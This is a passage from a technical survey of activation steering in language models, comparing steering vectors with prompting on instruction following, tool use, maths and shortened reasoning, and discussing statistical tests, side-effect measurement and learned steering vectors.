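*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares edits with prompting on tasks closer to ordinary use. It tests Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B with five editing methods: CAA, two vectors from principal components, one from a classifier's weights, and Inference-Time Intervention. It also tests an edit that uses an SAE feature, but only on Gemma.

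Each cell in the table gives the percentage scores of the unedited model, the best edit and prompting, in that order. The best edit is whichever of the five or six scored highest on that row. This somewhat overstates how well editing works, since nobody would know in advance which edit to pick.

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction constraints | 3.2 / 39.3 / 95.6 | 0.5 / 28.0 / 90.9 | 0.5 / 34.0 / 89.9 |
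| Tool use: right first decision | 32.0 / 42.0 / 40.5 | 25.7 / 29.2 / 41.0 | 38.7 / 46.3 / 65.7 |
| Tool use: right decision and follow-up | 13.0 / 18.3 / 24.5 | 2.0 / 4.0 / 20.8 | 20.5 / 26.5 / 45.3 |
| Tool use: whole conversation | 8.3 / 10.5 / 9.5 | 3.0 / 7.0 / 4.7 | 0.5 / 1.2 / 1.0 |
| Maths: MATH500 | 81.4 / 84.3 / 79.3 | 48.6 / 51.8 / 52.1 | 50.4 / 51.1 / 47.9 |
| Maths: AMC 2023 | 60.0 / 60.0 / 57.5 | 25.0 / 35.0 / 22.5 | 12.5 / 15.0 / 7.5 |
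| Maths: AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 26.7 / 20.0 | 6.7 / 10.0 / 6.7 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Shorter reasoning: change in length | 0 / −3.2 / −41.5 | 0 / −22.8 / −29.6 | 0 / −2.3 / −38.4 |
| Shorter reasoning: accuracy at that length | 80.6 / 81.8 / 77.0 | 50.6 / 33.8 / 47.2 | 48.4 / 48.4 / 43.8 |
| Safety awareness | 37.2 / 48.3 / 46.9 | 34.7 / 46.1 / 51.1 | 33.8 / 51.1 / 48.9 |

**Instruction constraints.** The model receives an ordinary question, and the edit alone has to make the answer obey a rule. A program checks the rule, then Qwen3 8B judges whether the answer is coherent and adequate. Results varied widely by rule. Four of the edits produced acceptable all-lowercase answers 79% to 90% of the time. For answers of exactly one sentence, the best edit reached 71% on Qwen, 29% on Llama and 13% on Gemma. No edit got answers to end with a question more than 15.5% of the time, and the rate for unedited Qwen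 was 16%. Every edit scored zero on every model for ending with the exact words "Hope this helps!". Prompting scored at least 86% on all five rules.

This pattern fits how the edits work, since a constant vector is applied equally to every token, as is a lowercase rule. A constant vector is poorly suited to producing a fixed ending, which requires particular words once, at the right moment. The comparison also favored the edits, because Cai and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each rule using the same 200 questions they used for the final scores, and did no such search for prompting.

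Inference-Time Intervention barely changed the scores because of how it selects attention heads. It picks the heads whose outputs best separate positive from negative examples, but a head's output can show whether the prompt contains an instruction even if the head doesn't help the model carry it out. Qwen has 1,152 heads, and for each rule, between 643 and 745 of them separated the 40 validation examples perfectly. The method needed 48, so its tie-breaking determined which ones it used. The same problem applies to other methods that pick their targets with a classifier.

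**Tool use.** The model sees a request and some tools, and has to call a tool, ask for missing details, or explain that no available tool can help. One measure scores this first decision, and a second also requires a correct call after the user supplies the missing details. On Qwen, one edit scored 42.0% on the first measure, compared with 40.5% for prompting, but 16.3% on the second, compared with 24.5% for prompting. Scoring only the first decision would have made this edit look better than prompting.

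The best edits beat prompting on whole conversations, where the tools actually run and later steps depend on earlier ones, but even the most successful edited model failed 93% of the time. Out of 600 conversations, Gemma completed seven with its best edit and six with prompting. The gap was larger for Llama, which completed 42 with its best edit, 28 with prompting and 18 unedited.

**Shorter reasoning.** Prompting shortened Qwen's reasoning by 41.5% and lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, while no edit shortened it by more than 3.2%. One edit shortened Llama's reasoning by 22.8%, but its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting shortened Llama's reasoning more than that edit did and lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points.

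**Safety awareness.** The model reads a command that an agent proposes to run and labels it safe or unsafe. The best edits beat prompting slightly on Qwen and Gemma, but all these scores look poor beside those from answering "safe" every time. Because most of the commands were safe, that would have scored 65% on Qwen's set, 75% on Llama's and 86% on Gemma's. It would also have missed every dangerous command, but it shows that the gains in accuracy came from correcting a bias. The unedited models called nearly everything unsafe, and the edits made them do so less often. On tasks with a harmful aim, Qwen and Gemma labelled every command unsafe under every method, including the harmless ones.

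Prompting was weakest on **maths**. It lowered MATH500 accuracy on Qwen and Gemma, although on Llama it narrowly beat the best edit. This makes sense, because an instruction to reason well, unlike "answer in lowercase", mostly doesn't tell a model what to do. If editing has an advantage over prompting, it is probably for behaviour that is hard to describe.

Cai and colleagues also prove that, for one fixed context and a small change, an ideal edit vector does at least as well as any prompt whose only effect is a shift of the same size at the same place. Real cases differ from this. A prompt stays in the context, where it can keep affecting every later layer and token. The ideal vector may also change from one context to the next, whereas CAA uses the same one throughout.

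The same analysis shows how much of the gain remains when an edit must avoid a side effect. This depends on the angle θ between the direction that raises the target fastest and the direction that changes some other ability fastest. For small edits, the best vector that leaves the other ability unchanged keeps a fraction sin θ of the gain possible without that restriction. It keeps all of the gain at 90 degrees, half at 30 degrees, and none at 0 degrees. Some pairs of target and ability may therefore be hard to separate, at least at the edited layer, however carefully the experimenter tunes the edit.

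### Whether a gain in maths could be luck

Qwen's MATH500 result looks like the best evidence in the table for editing. The experimenters built the vectors from 160 problems, chose the settings on another 60, and tested once on the remaining 280, so the design is sound. The score rose from 81.43% (228 correct answers) to 84.29% (236).

Both versions of the model answered the same 280 problems, and a paired test makes use of that. An unpaired test, which treats the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of problems, gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large 37% of the time. The paired test leaves out every problem that both versions got right or both got wrong, and counts only those that the edited version alone got right (gains) or alone got wrong (losses). If the edit made no real difference, each of these would be equally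 likely to be a gain or a loss.

How strongly a net gain of eight problems supports the edit depends on how many problems it gained and lost. If it gained eight and lost none, the p-value is the chance of eight fair coin tosses all landing the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008. If it gained 20 and lost 12, the net gain is the same but the evidence is far weaker.

| Result | Gained | Lost | p-value |
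|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500, 228 to 236 of 280 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| The same totals | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| The same totals | 20 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024, 3 to 8 of 30 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Llama, AMC 2023, 10 to 14 of 40 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |

Readers can't distinguish these cases from the totals alone, so any paper that reports a gain should publish both counts. The edit was also the best of five on this test. A standard correction for choosing the best of five multiplies the p-value by five, so even 0.008 becomes 0.04. All five edits beat the unedited model, with between 232 and 236 correct answers. That is mildly encouraging, but the edits share the same training problems and the same test problems, so their results are far from independent.

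On AIME, accuracy rose from 10% to 26.67%, or from three correct answers to eight out of 30. Even if the edit didn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones, the p-value is 0.06. Six gains with no losses would give 0.03, so the net gain must be at least six problems to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. That is 20 percentage points on AIME and 15 on AMC, which has 40 problems. No edit improved Qwen's AMC score. These two out-of-distribution tests are too small to show whether the vector carried over. Larger test sets would help, as would repeated runs with and without the edit, because sampling alone can change the score.

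Losses need the same care. Three edits lowered Llama's AIME score from 6.7% to 3.3%, or from two correct answers to one.

### Why MMLU can miss damage that GSM8K shows

A benchmark detects an edit's side effects only if the edit acts during the benchmark as it does in normal use. Bhandari and Wade (2026) discovered this partway through *Steering Under Compression*, a study of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. They added a CAA vector at the last token position. When the model writes an answer, each new token becomes the last one, so the edit acts again at every step.

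They had planned to measure lost ability with MMLU. Each MMLU question takes one pass through the model, and the answer is scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, so the edit acted only once per question. Accuracy stayed flat however large they made α. As a control, they applied the edit at every position in the question, and accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. MMLU could therefore detect damage, but their normal edit acted too little during the test for the flat accuracy to show that it was harmless.

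They switched to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and let the model write out its reasoning for up to 512 tokens. The edit then acts at every step of the solution, so mistakes can build up. If an edit spoils 2% of reasoning steps, accuracy on a one-step task falls by about two points, but a ten-step solution has no spoiled steps only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time.

This also applies to SteerScope, which scores five of its eleven side effects, including MMLU and SuperGLUE, from the probabilities of fixed answer options. Methods that edit every token of the question can still lower those scores. But damage that builds up over a long answer would appear mainly in MATH and IFEval, which allow up to 1,024 tokens, so the composite score may understate the harm for anyone who needs long answers.

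### Comparing ability at equal effect

Because equal values of α need not mean equal effects, Bhandari and Wade compare the loss of ability at the strengths where two versions of a model show the same change in behaviour:

1. Measure the target behaviour, E(α), over a range of strengths.
2. Choose a level to match, such as halfway between the unedited behaviour and the most extreme value: E* = E(0) + f × (extreme − E(0)), with f = 0.5.
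3. For each version, find the strength α* at which its behaviour reaches that level.
4. Compute the cost as ability(0) − ability(α*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at strength α = 2 vector A makes 60% of answers cheerful and lowers the GSM8K score by four points, while vector B makes 80% cheerful and lowers it by seven. If B at α = 1.3 also makes 60% cheerful but lowers the score by only two points, B is the better vector, even though it does more harm at α = 2. A prompt usually has no adjustable strength, so it can be included by first measuring its effect and then finding the strength at which the edit has the same effect.

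By this method, making answers more positive in tone lowered GSM8K accuracy by two to five points in the three models tested at full precision. Storing the weights in 8 bits changed that loss by −1.0 points (90% interval −2.6 to +0.7). The interval lies within the three-point margin the study had set in advance for calling two losses equivalent. For 4-bit weights, the interval ran from −6.7 to +3.3 points, which is too wide to show whether the losses were equivalent.

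Any drop in accuracy from editing should be reported with the unedited score, as the 4-bit version of Mistral 7B shows. Compression alone cut its GSM8K accuracy from about 54% to about 36%. Editing then lowered accuracy by eight points less than it did at full precision, but there was less accuracy left to lose.

The method fails when the most extreme value comes from the model breaking down. Bhandari and Wade also steered the models towards longer reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B's typical answer grew from 203 tokens to 258 as α rose to 40, but at higher strengths every answer failed and the recorded length dropped to zero. Because zero is further from 203 than 258 is, the formula took zero as the extreme and set the halfway level at about 102 tokens, even though the edit was meant to make answers longer. It therefore picked a strength between those where answers still worked and those where they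 all failed. Across the models, the measured loss averaged 8 points where the neighbouring strengths were clean and 53 points where at least 30% of answers had failed.

The repair is to discard every strength at which more than 10% of answers fail, then look for the extreme among the rest. With the peak at 258 tokens, Qwen's halfway level becomes about 230, which is a sensible target. The repair did not help with shorter reasoning, because the effect was too small to match. Depending on the model, answers shrank by 12% to 30% at best before the output became empty. Llama reached about 30%, not far from the 22.8% that another edit achieved in RealControlBench while losing a third of its correct answers.

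## Mathematical reasoning

People edit activations on maths problems for three reasons, and each needs its own measure. The first is to raise accuracy over a whole set of problems. The second is to change how long the model reasons, usually to save tokens, since a reasoning-trained model can write thousands before it answers. The third is rescue, turning a wrong answer into a right one on problems the unedited model solves only some of the time.

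An edit can correct many wrong answers with little change in overall accuracy. *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026) maps a vector from a larger model into Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B Instruct. On one word problem, the unedited model wrote the correct equation, D + (D + 7) + 2D = 43, but solved it incorrectly, getting D = 10. The edited model wrote the same equation, expanded it step by step and found D = 9. Over 4,800 held-out MATH problems, however, the edit changed the correctness of 350 answers, 183 in one direction and 167 in the other. The net change was 16 problems, or a third of a percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.4 on the paired test from the previous section.

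Rescue figures alone are therefore a poor measure of accuracy. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) steers small models using other models and reports correction rates of 8.5% to 43.3% on GSM8K across 20 pairs of models. Each rate is the highest found across a grid of layers and steering strengths. The models that responded best also varied by task, with Phi-3 Mini first on TruthfulQA and last on GSM8K.

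### Training a vector by reinforcement learning

The largest gains in maths come from learned vectors. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, put one vector at the end of every layer and trained the whole set with reinforcement learning:

1. Freeze the model's weights and set every vector to zero, so that the model starts out unedited.
2. Sample N solutions to a problem.
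3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer inside a required box, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Subtract the average reward for that problem from each solution's reward. The result, a, is called the advantage.
5. Adjust the vectors to make solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.
6. Sample new solutions from the edited model and repeat.

Step 5 follows the gradient

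average of a × ∇ log p(solution | problem),

where ∇ covers only the entries of the vectors. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no influence on the vectors.

For Llama 3.1 8B, this means training 32 vectors of 4,096 entries, or 131,072 numbers, in a model with 8 billion weights. Training also sets each vector's length, so there is no separate strength to tune afterwards. The learning rate still has to be chosen carefully, because in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) the vectors needed a much larger one than full fine-tuning or LoRA did.

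### Learned vectors against full fine-tuning

Sinii and colleagues gave full fine-tuning and a small LoRA the same kind of training and compared all three on four models. These are the percentage scores when the training and test problems came from the same dataset, averaged over eight attempts per problem:

| Model | Dataset | Unedited | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
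| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

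The study also tested each trained model on the other dataset, which makes 16 comparisons. The vectors recovered about 80% or more of the gain from full fine-tuning in every comparison. They came within two points of full fine-tuning or beat it in eight comparisons, and fell four to seven points short in the other eight. Four of those shortfalls were with Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B and three were with the pretrained Llama.

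On GSM8K, LoRA closed most of the gap with full fine-tuning, reducing it from 6.6 points to 1.1 for Qwen 2.5 Math and from 6.1 to about 2 for Llama. This is plausible because LoRA's change depends on the current token, whereas a vector adds the same thing to every token. The paper's claim that LoRA always closes the remaining gap is too strong, because the pretrained Llama with LoRA still trailed full fine-tuning by three points on MATH.

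Trained steering vectors beat full fine-tuning by up to 7.9 points on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to the vectors having few trained values, which makes overfitting less likely. But they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full fine-tuning may have scored lower because its settings were poor.

Some of the improvement in the models that jumped from around 1% to over 70% probably comes from learning to present the answer correctly. The grader gives no credit for a correct answer outside the box, and a pretrained model hasn't been trained to follow an instruction to put it there. The 21-point rise for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a better indication of the gain in problem solving, because that model already scored 66% before the edit.

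These vectors also carried over well between the two datasets. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 48.5% on the harder MATH problems with vectors trained on GSM8K's school problems, compared with 50.8% with vectors trained on MATH. The difference was under four points in all four models.

### What the vectors do at different depths

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for Qwen 2.5 Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Vectors at all layers raised Llama's MATH500 score from 52.5% to 57.6%, the same score as full fine-tuning.

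That comparison mixes two ways of generating text. The 52.5% comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, while the 57.6% comes from sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. With sampling, the unedited model scored only 34.6%, so the vectors added 23 points. Switching the unedited model to greedy decoding would have added 18 of those points without the vectors. Much of the vectors' effect was to make sampled answers as reliable as greedy ones, and the improvement beyond that is about five points. Qwen gained far more. The vectors raised its sampled MATH500 score from 37.7% to 79.8%, compared with 52.2% for the unedited model with greedy decoding and 79.6% for full fine-tuning.

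To find out where the improvement comes from, the researchers also trained a single vector at each layer in turn. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for selected layers, with layers numbered from 0.

| Edited layer | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| 0 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| 9 | 37.6 | 40.5 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
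| 14 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| 20 | 36.6 | 36.5 | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| 23 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 21.1 | 22.8 |
| Second from last | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Last | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| All layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

(The greedy scores published for Llama's all-layer vectors match the sampled ones to the last digit, error margins included, so the table leaves them out.)

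With sampling, no single layer's vector matches the full set on average, though layer 9's alone brought Llama to 56.9% on MATH500. With greedy decoding, the vectors for four of Qwen's layers each slightly beat the full set when used alone. Sinii and colleagues infer that a single vector can reach the right mechanism but can't narrow the model's choice of next token enough, so sampling still produces mistakes.

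The dip at Qwen's layer 23 and the similar one at layer 24 occur because layer 25 rescales its input before using it, which weakens the vector. A vector trained just after the rescaling recovered most of the lost accuracy. Someone who tried only layers 23 and 24 could easily have concluded that late edits don't help with maths.

A vector added at the last layer mainly changes how the answer starts. No later layer processes it, so it can only make some tokens more probable and others less. In Qwen it makes "To" more probable, almost entirely as the first word of the answer. Starting the unedited model's answers with "To" raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the word is "Step" and the effect is smaller. With greedy decoding, starting Llama's answers with "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps changing token probabilities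 long after the first word.

**The second-last layer** has one more block of processing to work with. Its vector raises words about procedure, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", along with line breaks and the markers that open comments in Python code. In both models, well over half of the gain remained when the vector skipped the last attention block and entered at the feed-forward block. In Qwen, the rest passed through a single attention head without altering where that head looked. This is possible because a head outputs a weighted average over tokens, with weights wⱼ that add up to 1. Adding the same vector s to every token gives

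Σ wⱼ(xⱼ + s)V = Σ wⱼxⱼV + sV,

so the head passes on the constant sV whatever the weights are. Llama had no single head of this kind.

The effects of vectors at earlier layers are harder to explain. An early vector doesn't just reproduce what a later one would do. By the time its shift reaches a later layer, it is nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. Yet by the end of Qwen, the average shifts from all layers except the last have similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, so vectors at different layers seem to have much the same final effect. Vectors at the middle layers give the best single-layer results, but nobody has yet worked out how.

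### Vectors averaged from correct and incorrect solutions

CAA can produce a maths vector with less compute, by contrasting correct solutions with incorrect ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* on three reasoning-trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the models gained 0.3 to 0.9 points over baselines of 85.8% to 91.9%. On MATH500, they gained 0 to 0.6 points over baselines of 85.6% to 94.2%, or at most three problems out of 500.

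A vector built by contrasting correct and wrong solutions may partly encode how easy the problem was, because wrong solutions come more often from hard problems. The maths vectors that Cai and colleagues tested in RealControlBench have a similar weakness. They contrast correct solutions by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, with the edited model's own attempts, so they mix correctness with GPT-5.1's style.

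Chen and colleagues improved the contrast by choosing better examples. They noticed that when these models write out an answer after reasoning, they tend to read back through the reasoning in order. For each answer token, the researchers calculate the centre of its attention,

y = Σ tⱼ pⱼ,

where tⱼ is a position in the reasoning, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and pⱼ is the share of attention that goes there. A token that splits its attention equally between positions 0.25 and 0.5 has a centre of 0.375. In most correct solutions, this centre moves steadily forward and attention keeps returning to a few key steps. Three people looked for the pattern in 200 solutions. They found it in 159 of the 171 correct ones and in 3 of the 26 incorrect ones, and disagreed about the remaining three.

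The researchers scored every solution for this pattern. They kept the 80% of correct solutions that showed it best and the 80% of incorrect ones that showed it least, then computed vectors as before. Gains rose to between 0.6 and 2.6 points, depending on the model, the dataset and how the vector was computed. Part of the improvement may come from having more solutions to choose from. When the selection drew on the same pool as plain CAA, it only matched or slightly beat plain CAA, although it needed fewer examples. An orderly reading pattern may also be a result of clean reasoning, in which case encouraging it would do little for a solution that had already gone wrong.

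Averaged vectors clearly improve accuracy less than vectors trained by reinforcement learning, but the models' different starting accuracies exaggerate the gap, since a model at 86% cannot gain 21 points. The share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. The best result above for averaged vectors removed 18% of one model's errors on GSM8K, while the learned vectors removed 62% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's.

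There is less evidence on whether vectors transfer to other datasets. Plain CAA vectors from GSM8K raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points on SVAMP, another set of school word problems, which is as much as they raised it on GSM8K. Vectors from MATH500 increased the number of AIME problems solved by one or two out of 60. So averaged vectors can transfer, but the effects are too small to measure well, and the AMC and AIME tests in RealControlBench had too few problems to settle the question.

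*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) gives a less favourable result. It tests vectors from a classifier, CAA and direct optimisation on multi-step arithmetic problems. All three moved some answers towards correctness and others away from it, and none gave a consistent gain on held-out problems. Editing before every step instead of only the first changed more answers, but the extra changes were mostly for the worse. Since the optimised vectors failed too, training a vector doesn't guarantee a gain.

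### SPARK, which looks for under-activated problems

Much of the damage in these experiments comes from editing problems that the model would have solved anyway. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, try to edit only hard problems on which the model's activations respond unusually weakly. To measure the response, they add a little random noise to the input and record how far the activations move relative to their length. Longer prompts tend to give smaller responses, so the researchers fit a line that predicts the response χ from the prompt's length T and keep only the remainder:

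log χ − (a + b log T).

A negative remainder marks a problem as under-activated for its length.

The researchers derive the direction from problems that the model solves with a strong response. For each problem, they take the activation when worked examples precede it and subtract the activation for the problem alone, then average these differences. The resulting vector is a compressed form of prompting with examples, so ordinary prompting with the same examples is an obvious comparison, but the published results don't include it.

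| Model | GSM8K, unedited | GSM8K, best edit | MATH500, unedited | MATH500, best edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55.8 | 56.3 | 52.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7 | 90.5 | 82.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.1 | 93.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | – | – | 85.4 | 86.4 |

The table's best edit is the one that scored highest in a sweep over strengths on the test problems, so the table overstates the method's gains. Qwen3 8B's improvement on MATH500 does not depend on this selection, because all eight strengths beat the unedited model, by 2.3 points on average and 3.2 at best. A random direction gained 0.2 points and a direction derived from easy problems gained 0.8, which suggests that the choice of source problems matters.

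In one of the rescued problems, the task is to find x⁶ + x⁻⁶, given that x² − 3x + 1 = 0. Both versions of the model found that x³ + x⁻³ = 18. The unedited version then squared 18 and answered 324, omitting the cross term, while the edited version subtracted that term, 2, and got the correct answer, 322. One would expect an edit to be able to fix this kind of algebra slip, since the model had already done the difficult part.

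It is unclear whether SPARK harms performance on easy problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it causes little disruption there, but they publish no GSM8K or MATH500 scores by difficulty. Overall GSM8K accuracy never fell more than 0.2 points below the unedited score. However, the wrong editing strength severely harmed the reasoning-trained DeepSeek model. Doubling the strength (α) from 0.5 to 1 cut its MATH500 accuracy from 86.2% to 32.0% and lengthened its answers from about 4,400 tokens to 7,500.

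### VERS, which shortens reasoning

Reasoning-trained models often stop to check their work, and many of those checks change nothing. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tries to steer Qwen3 1.7B to skip such checks. The steering direction comes from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other turns a description back into an activation.

Vitenko took one correct solution in which the model was about to express doubt, with words such as "Wait" or "But", at 35 places. At each place the first model described the activation, and its description ended with a guess at what would come next. Vitenko replaced the guess with a statement that the solution carries on. The second model turned the original and altered descriptions into vectors, and the average difference, scaled to length one, is the direction N. During generation, the edit applies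 at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N.

With α = 1, the added vector has the same magnitude as the activation. N is the same for every problem. Only the timing and magnitude of the added vector depend on the input, so VERS adapts to each problem less than SPARK does.

The table compares VERS with a prompt that asks the model to solve the problem concisely. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

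| Questions | Unedited accuracy | VERS: tokens saved | VERS: accuracy | Prompt: tokens saved | Prompt: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 997 easy ones | 98.9% | 42.9% | −0.8 | 37.0% | −0.6 |
| GSM8K, all 1,319 | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.8 | 34.9% | −0.1 |
| GSM8K, the other 322 | 63.3% | 51.0% | −0.2 | 32.1% | +2.6 |
| MATH500 | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.1 | 23.9% | −1.8 |
| 128 competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 | – | – |

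VERS slightly reduced accuracy on easy problems. On 997 questions that the model had solved in all four earlier attempts, accuracy fell from 98.92% to 98.14%, with a 95% interval for the loss of 0.27 to 1.29 points. Accuracy started so close to 100% that this test could show harm but hardly any benefit.

The losses were larger on harder problems. On MATH500, they rose from zero at official difficulty level 1 to 8.2 points at level 5. On the competition problems, the model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. Versions of N for larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion parameters, still lost 3 to 6 points on those problems.

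Vitenko suspects that more of the checks are needed on hard problems, and tried to keep the edit from removing useful ones. In one sample, only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt corrected a wrong answer, while 41% began and ended with a right answer. A classifier predicted fairly well from the activations when a useful check was about to start. But switching the edit off at those moments preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random, and it saved fewer tokens. Building N only from useless checks made no difference, because the resulting vector pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before.

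Reversing N made the model reason longer and check more, but didn't make it better at maths. At a quarter of full strength, answers grew by 35% and expressions of doubt nearly doubled, with no clear change in accuracy. At full strength, more than half of the answers hit the length limit and accuracy fell by five points.

VERS saved far more tokens than the edits in RealControlBench, which shortened Qwen3 8B's reasoning by 3% at most. The one-line prompt came closer, saving somewhat fewer tokens than VERS. It also reduced accuracy less on MATH500 and scored 2.8 points higher than VERS on the harder GSM8K questions.

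### Whether an edit can only amplify what a model has

Sinii and colleagues use their 2025 results to argue that reinforcement learning doesn't create new reasoning abilities. They reason that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already contains, and that vectors recover most of the gain from full fine-tuning, so most of the gain must come from existing features. Their table supports the claim that vectors recover most of the gain. But they call the claim that vectors only amplify existing features a working assumption, so the results can't count as evidence for it.

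Whether the assumption is true depends on what it means for a model to have an ability. For example, a unit in a feed-forward block might output max(0, x − 5), where x never exceeds 3 in normal use, so the output is always zero. Adding a vector that raises x by 4 changes the output to max(0, x − 1), which is positive for every original x above 1. The weights haven't changed, so in one sense the model already had this computation. But it had never carried it out, and no amount of sampling from the unedited model would have shown it. "Already in the weights" is therefore too broad a standard, because it would cover nearly anything an edit could do.

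A more useful, behavioural version of the claim is that an edit raises the success rate only on problems that the unedited model sometimes solves. The best evidence for this is that one ordinary word, "To", produced most of the last-layer gain in Qwen. The 18 points that Llama could have gained from greedy decoding also fit the claim, because those correct answers were already the model's most probable ones.

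The training method calls for caution in interpreting these results. Reinforcement learning rewards only correct solutions the model itself produces, so a problem with no correct attempts has no effect on the vectors. A success rate of 0.63%, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B began on GSM8K, would still give about 13 correct solutions in a batch of 2,048, which is enough to start learning from. A vector trained this way will mostly strengthen existing successes, even if it could do more. Testing what vectors can do requires training them on worked solutions the model would not have found.

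Image generators provide a partial test of this kind. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that training only vectors with reinforcement learning produced larger gains than those of two models whose weights had been tuned by reinforcement learning. In a test of reproducing the effects of existing fine-tuning, a LoRA of the same size recovered more than vectors did for a model fine-tuned on example images, but not for the models tuned by reinforcement learning. This would be expected if examples can add content that is hard to store in a constant vector. It's uncertain how far these results apply to language models and maths.

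An edited model that reliably solves new problems that the unedited model practically never solves would be evidence against the behavioural claim. Average scores over eight attempts can't show this, because they can easily miss rare successes. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Researchers also need to set the threshold for "practically never" in advance, since a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. No successes in 1,000 attempts would put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

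The unedited model should get every reasonable chance in such a test, including worked examples in the prompt, a well-chosen opening word, and a grader that accepts correct answers outside the answer box. If it still failed 1,000 times on each of a hundred held-out problems, and the edited model then solved half of them, "amplification" would poorly describe the edit's effect.

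## Code and tool use

An edit could improve a model's code by changing its choice among options it already knows, such as the type of a variable or the language of a program. It could also make the model write a correct program where it would have written a wrong one. A constant vector is better suited to changing choices, because it can't hold the steps of any particular program. The results so far fit that expectation, but very few of them come from running code.

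### Correcting a predicted type

Python and TypeScript let programmers label some variables with the type of value they hold, such as text or a whole number, and leave others unlabelled. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied how well StarCoderBase, a family of code models, fills in a missing label. The model reads the code on both sides of the gap and then predicts the type. They built their vector as follows:

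1. Take a real file from GitHub in which the model predicts a type correctly. This is the positive prompt.
2. Change the file in ways that leave its meaning intact, by renaming a variable, renaming a type or deleting some other label.
3. Keep making changes until the model gets the type wrong. The changed file is the negative prompt.
4. Compute the difference in means over up to 2,000 pairs, using activations from the last token, a marker that tells the model to fill the gap.

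In one pair, the model correctly predicted that an argument named "config" was a dictionary. When the argument had a meaningless name, the model predicted "Repository" instead, although the function did the same thing.

Lucchetti and Guha added the vector at that last token, in five neighbouring layers. They tested it on programs from other source files, all of which the model got wrong before the edit. The table gives the percentage of these errors that the edit corrected in the 1-billion-parameter model.

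| Changes to the program | Python: own vector | Python: TypeScript vector | Python: random vector | TypeScript: own vector | TypeScript: Python vector | TypeScript: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Deleted labels | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Renamed variables | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| All kinds | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

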